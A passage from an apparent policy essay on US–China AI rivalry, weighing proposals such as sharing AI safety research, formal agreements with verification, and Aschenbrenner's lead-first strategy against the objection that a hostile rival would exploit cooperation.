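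Cooperation on safety looks easier, because no country benefits if a rival loses control of its AI or nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want to bring Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, and suggest that the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control. They point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

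They also think that sharing this research would signal cooperative intentions. In Kydd's terms the signal would be weak, because even a hostile United States would want Chinese AI to stay under control. That same interest makes the proposal safe, and the chance of preventing an accident is reason enough to do it. However, safety research is not always harmless to share with a competitor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers, helps make models behave as people want, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* credits it with making products like ChatGPT possible.

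Formal agreements would restrain both sides at once. Katzke and Gideon Futerman (2025) treat the race to superintelligence as a trust problem and conclude that cooperation is achievable with verification and enforcement. In *Against racing to AGI*, two of Rendall's co-authors also favour cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI adds that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, since both powers could then obtain transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance. But secret cheating may also be most advantageous when the contest is close. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept enough monitoring, and expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

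The standard objection to all these proposals is that an already hostile rival would exploit them. The objection is serious, though American critics have made it crudely. Transformer reported that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists, the head of the Meta-funded American Edge Project said American lawmakers who wanted more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Copeland's worry about future leaders strengthens the objection, because a China that responded well today might exploit the same arrangements later.

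The risk that China is hostile weighs more heavily against some proposals than others. A hostile China would gain little from shared alignment research or accident warnings, more from access to advanced models, and most from an American pause that it secretly ignored. This is a reason to begin with safety research and accident warnings. Such small steps are unlikely to reduce hostility by 16 points, but they would help mainly by testing whether China reciprocates. If it does, both sides could risk something larger.

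Aschenbrenner would reverse the order, with the United States securing its lead first and then offering China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. China could hardly exploit an opponent that had already won. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent this and that an American government with such power would make safety a priority. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The offer is also weak because a country strong enough to impose any terms could later break its promise. Chinese leaders would know this, so the prospect of a generous deal would give them little reason to stop racing.
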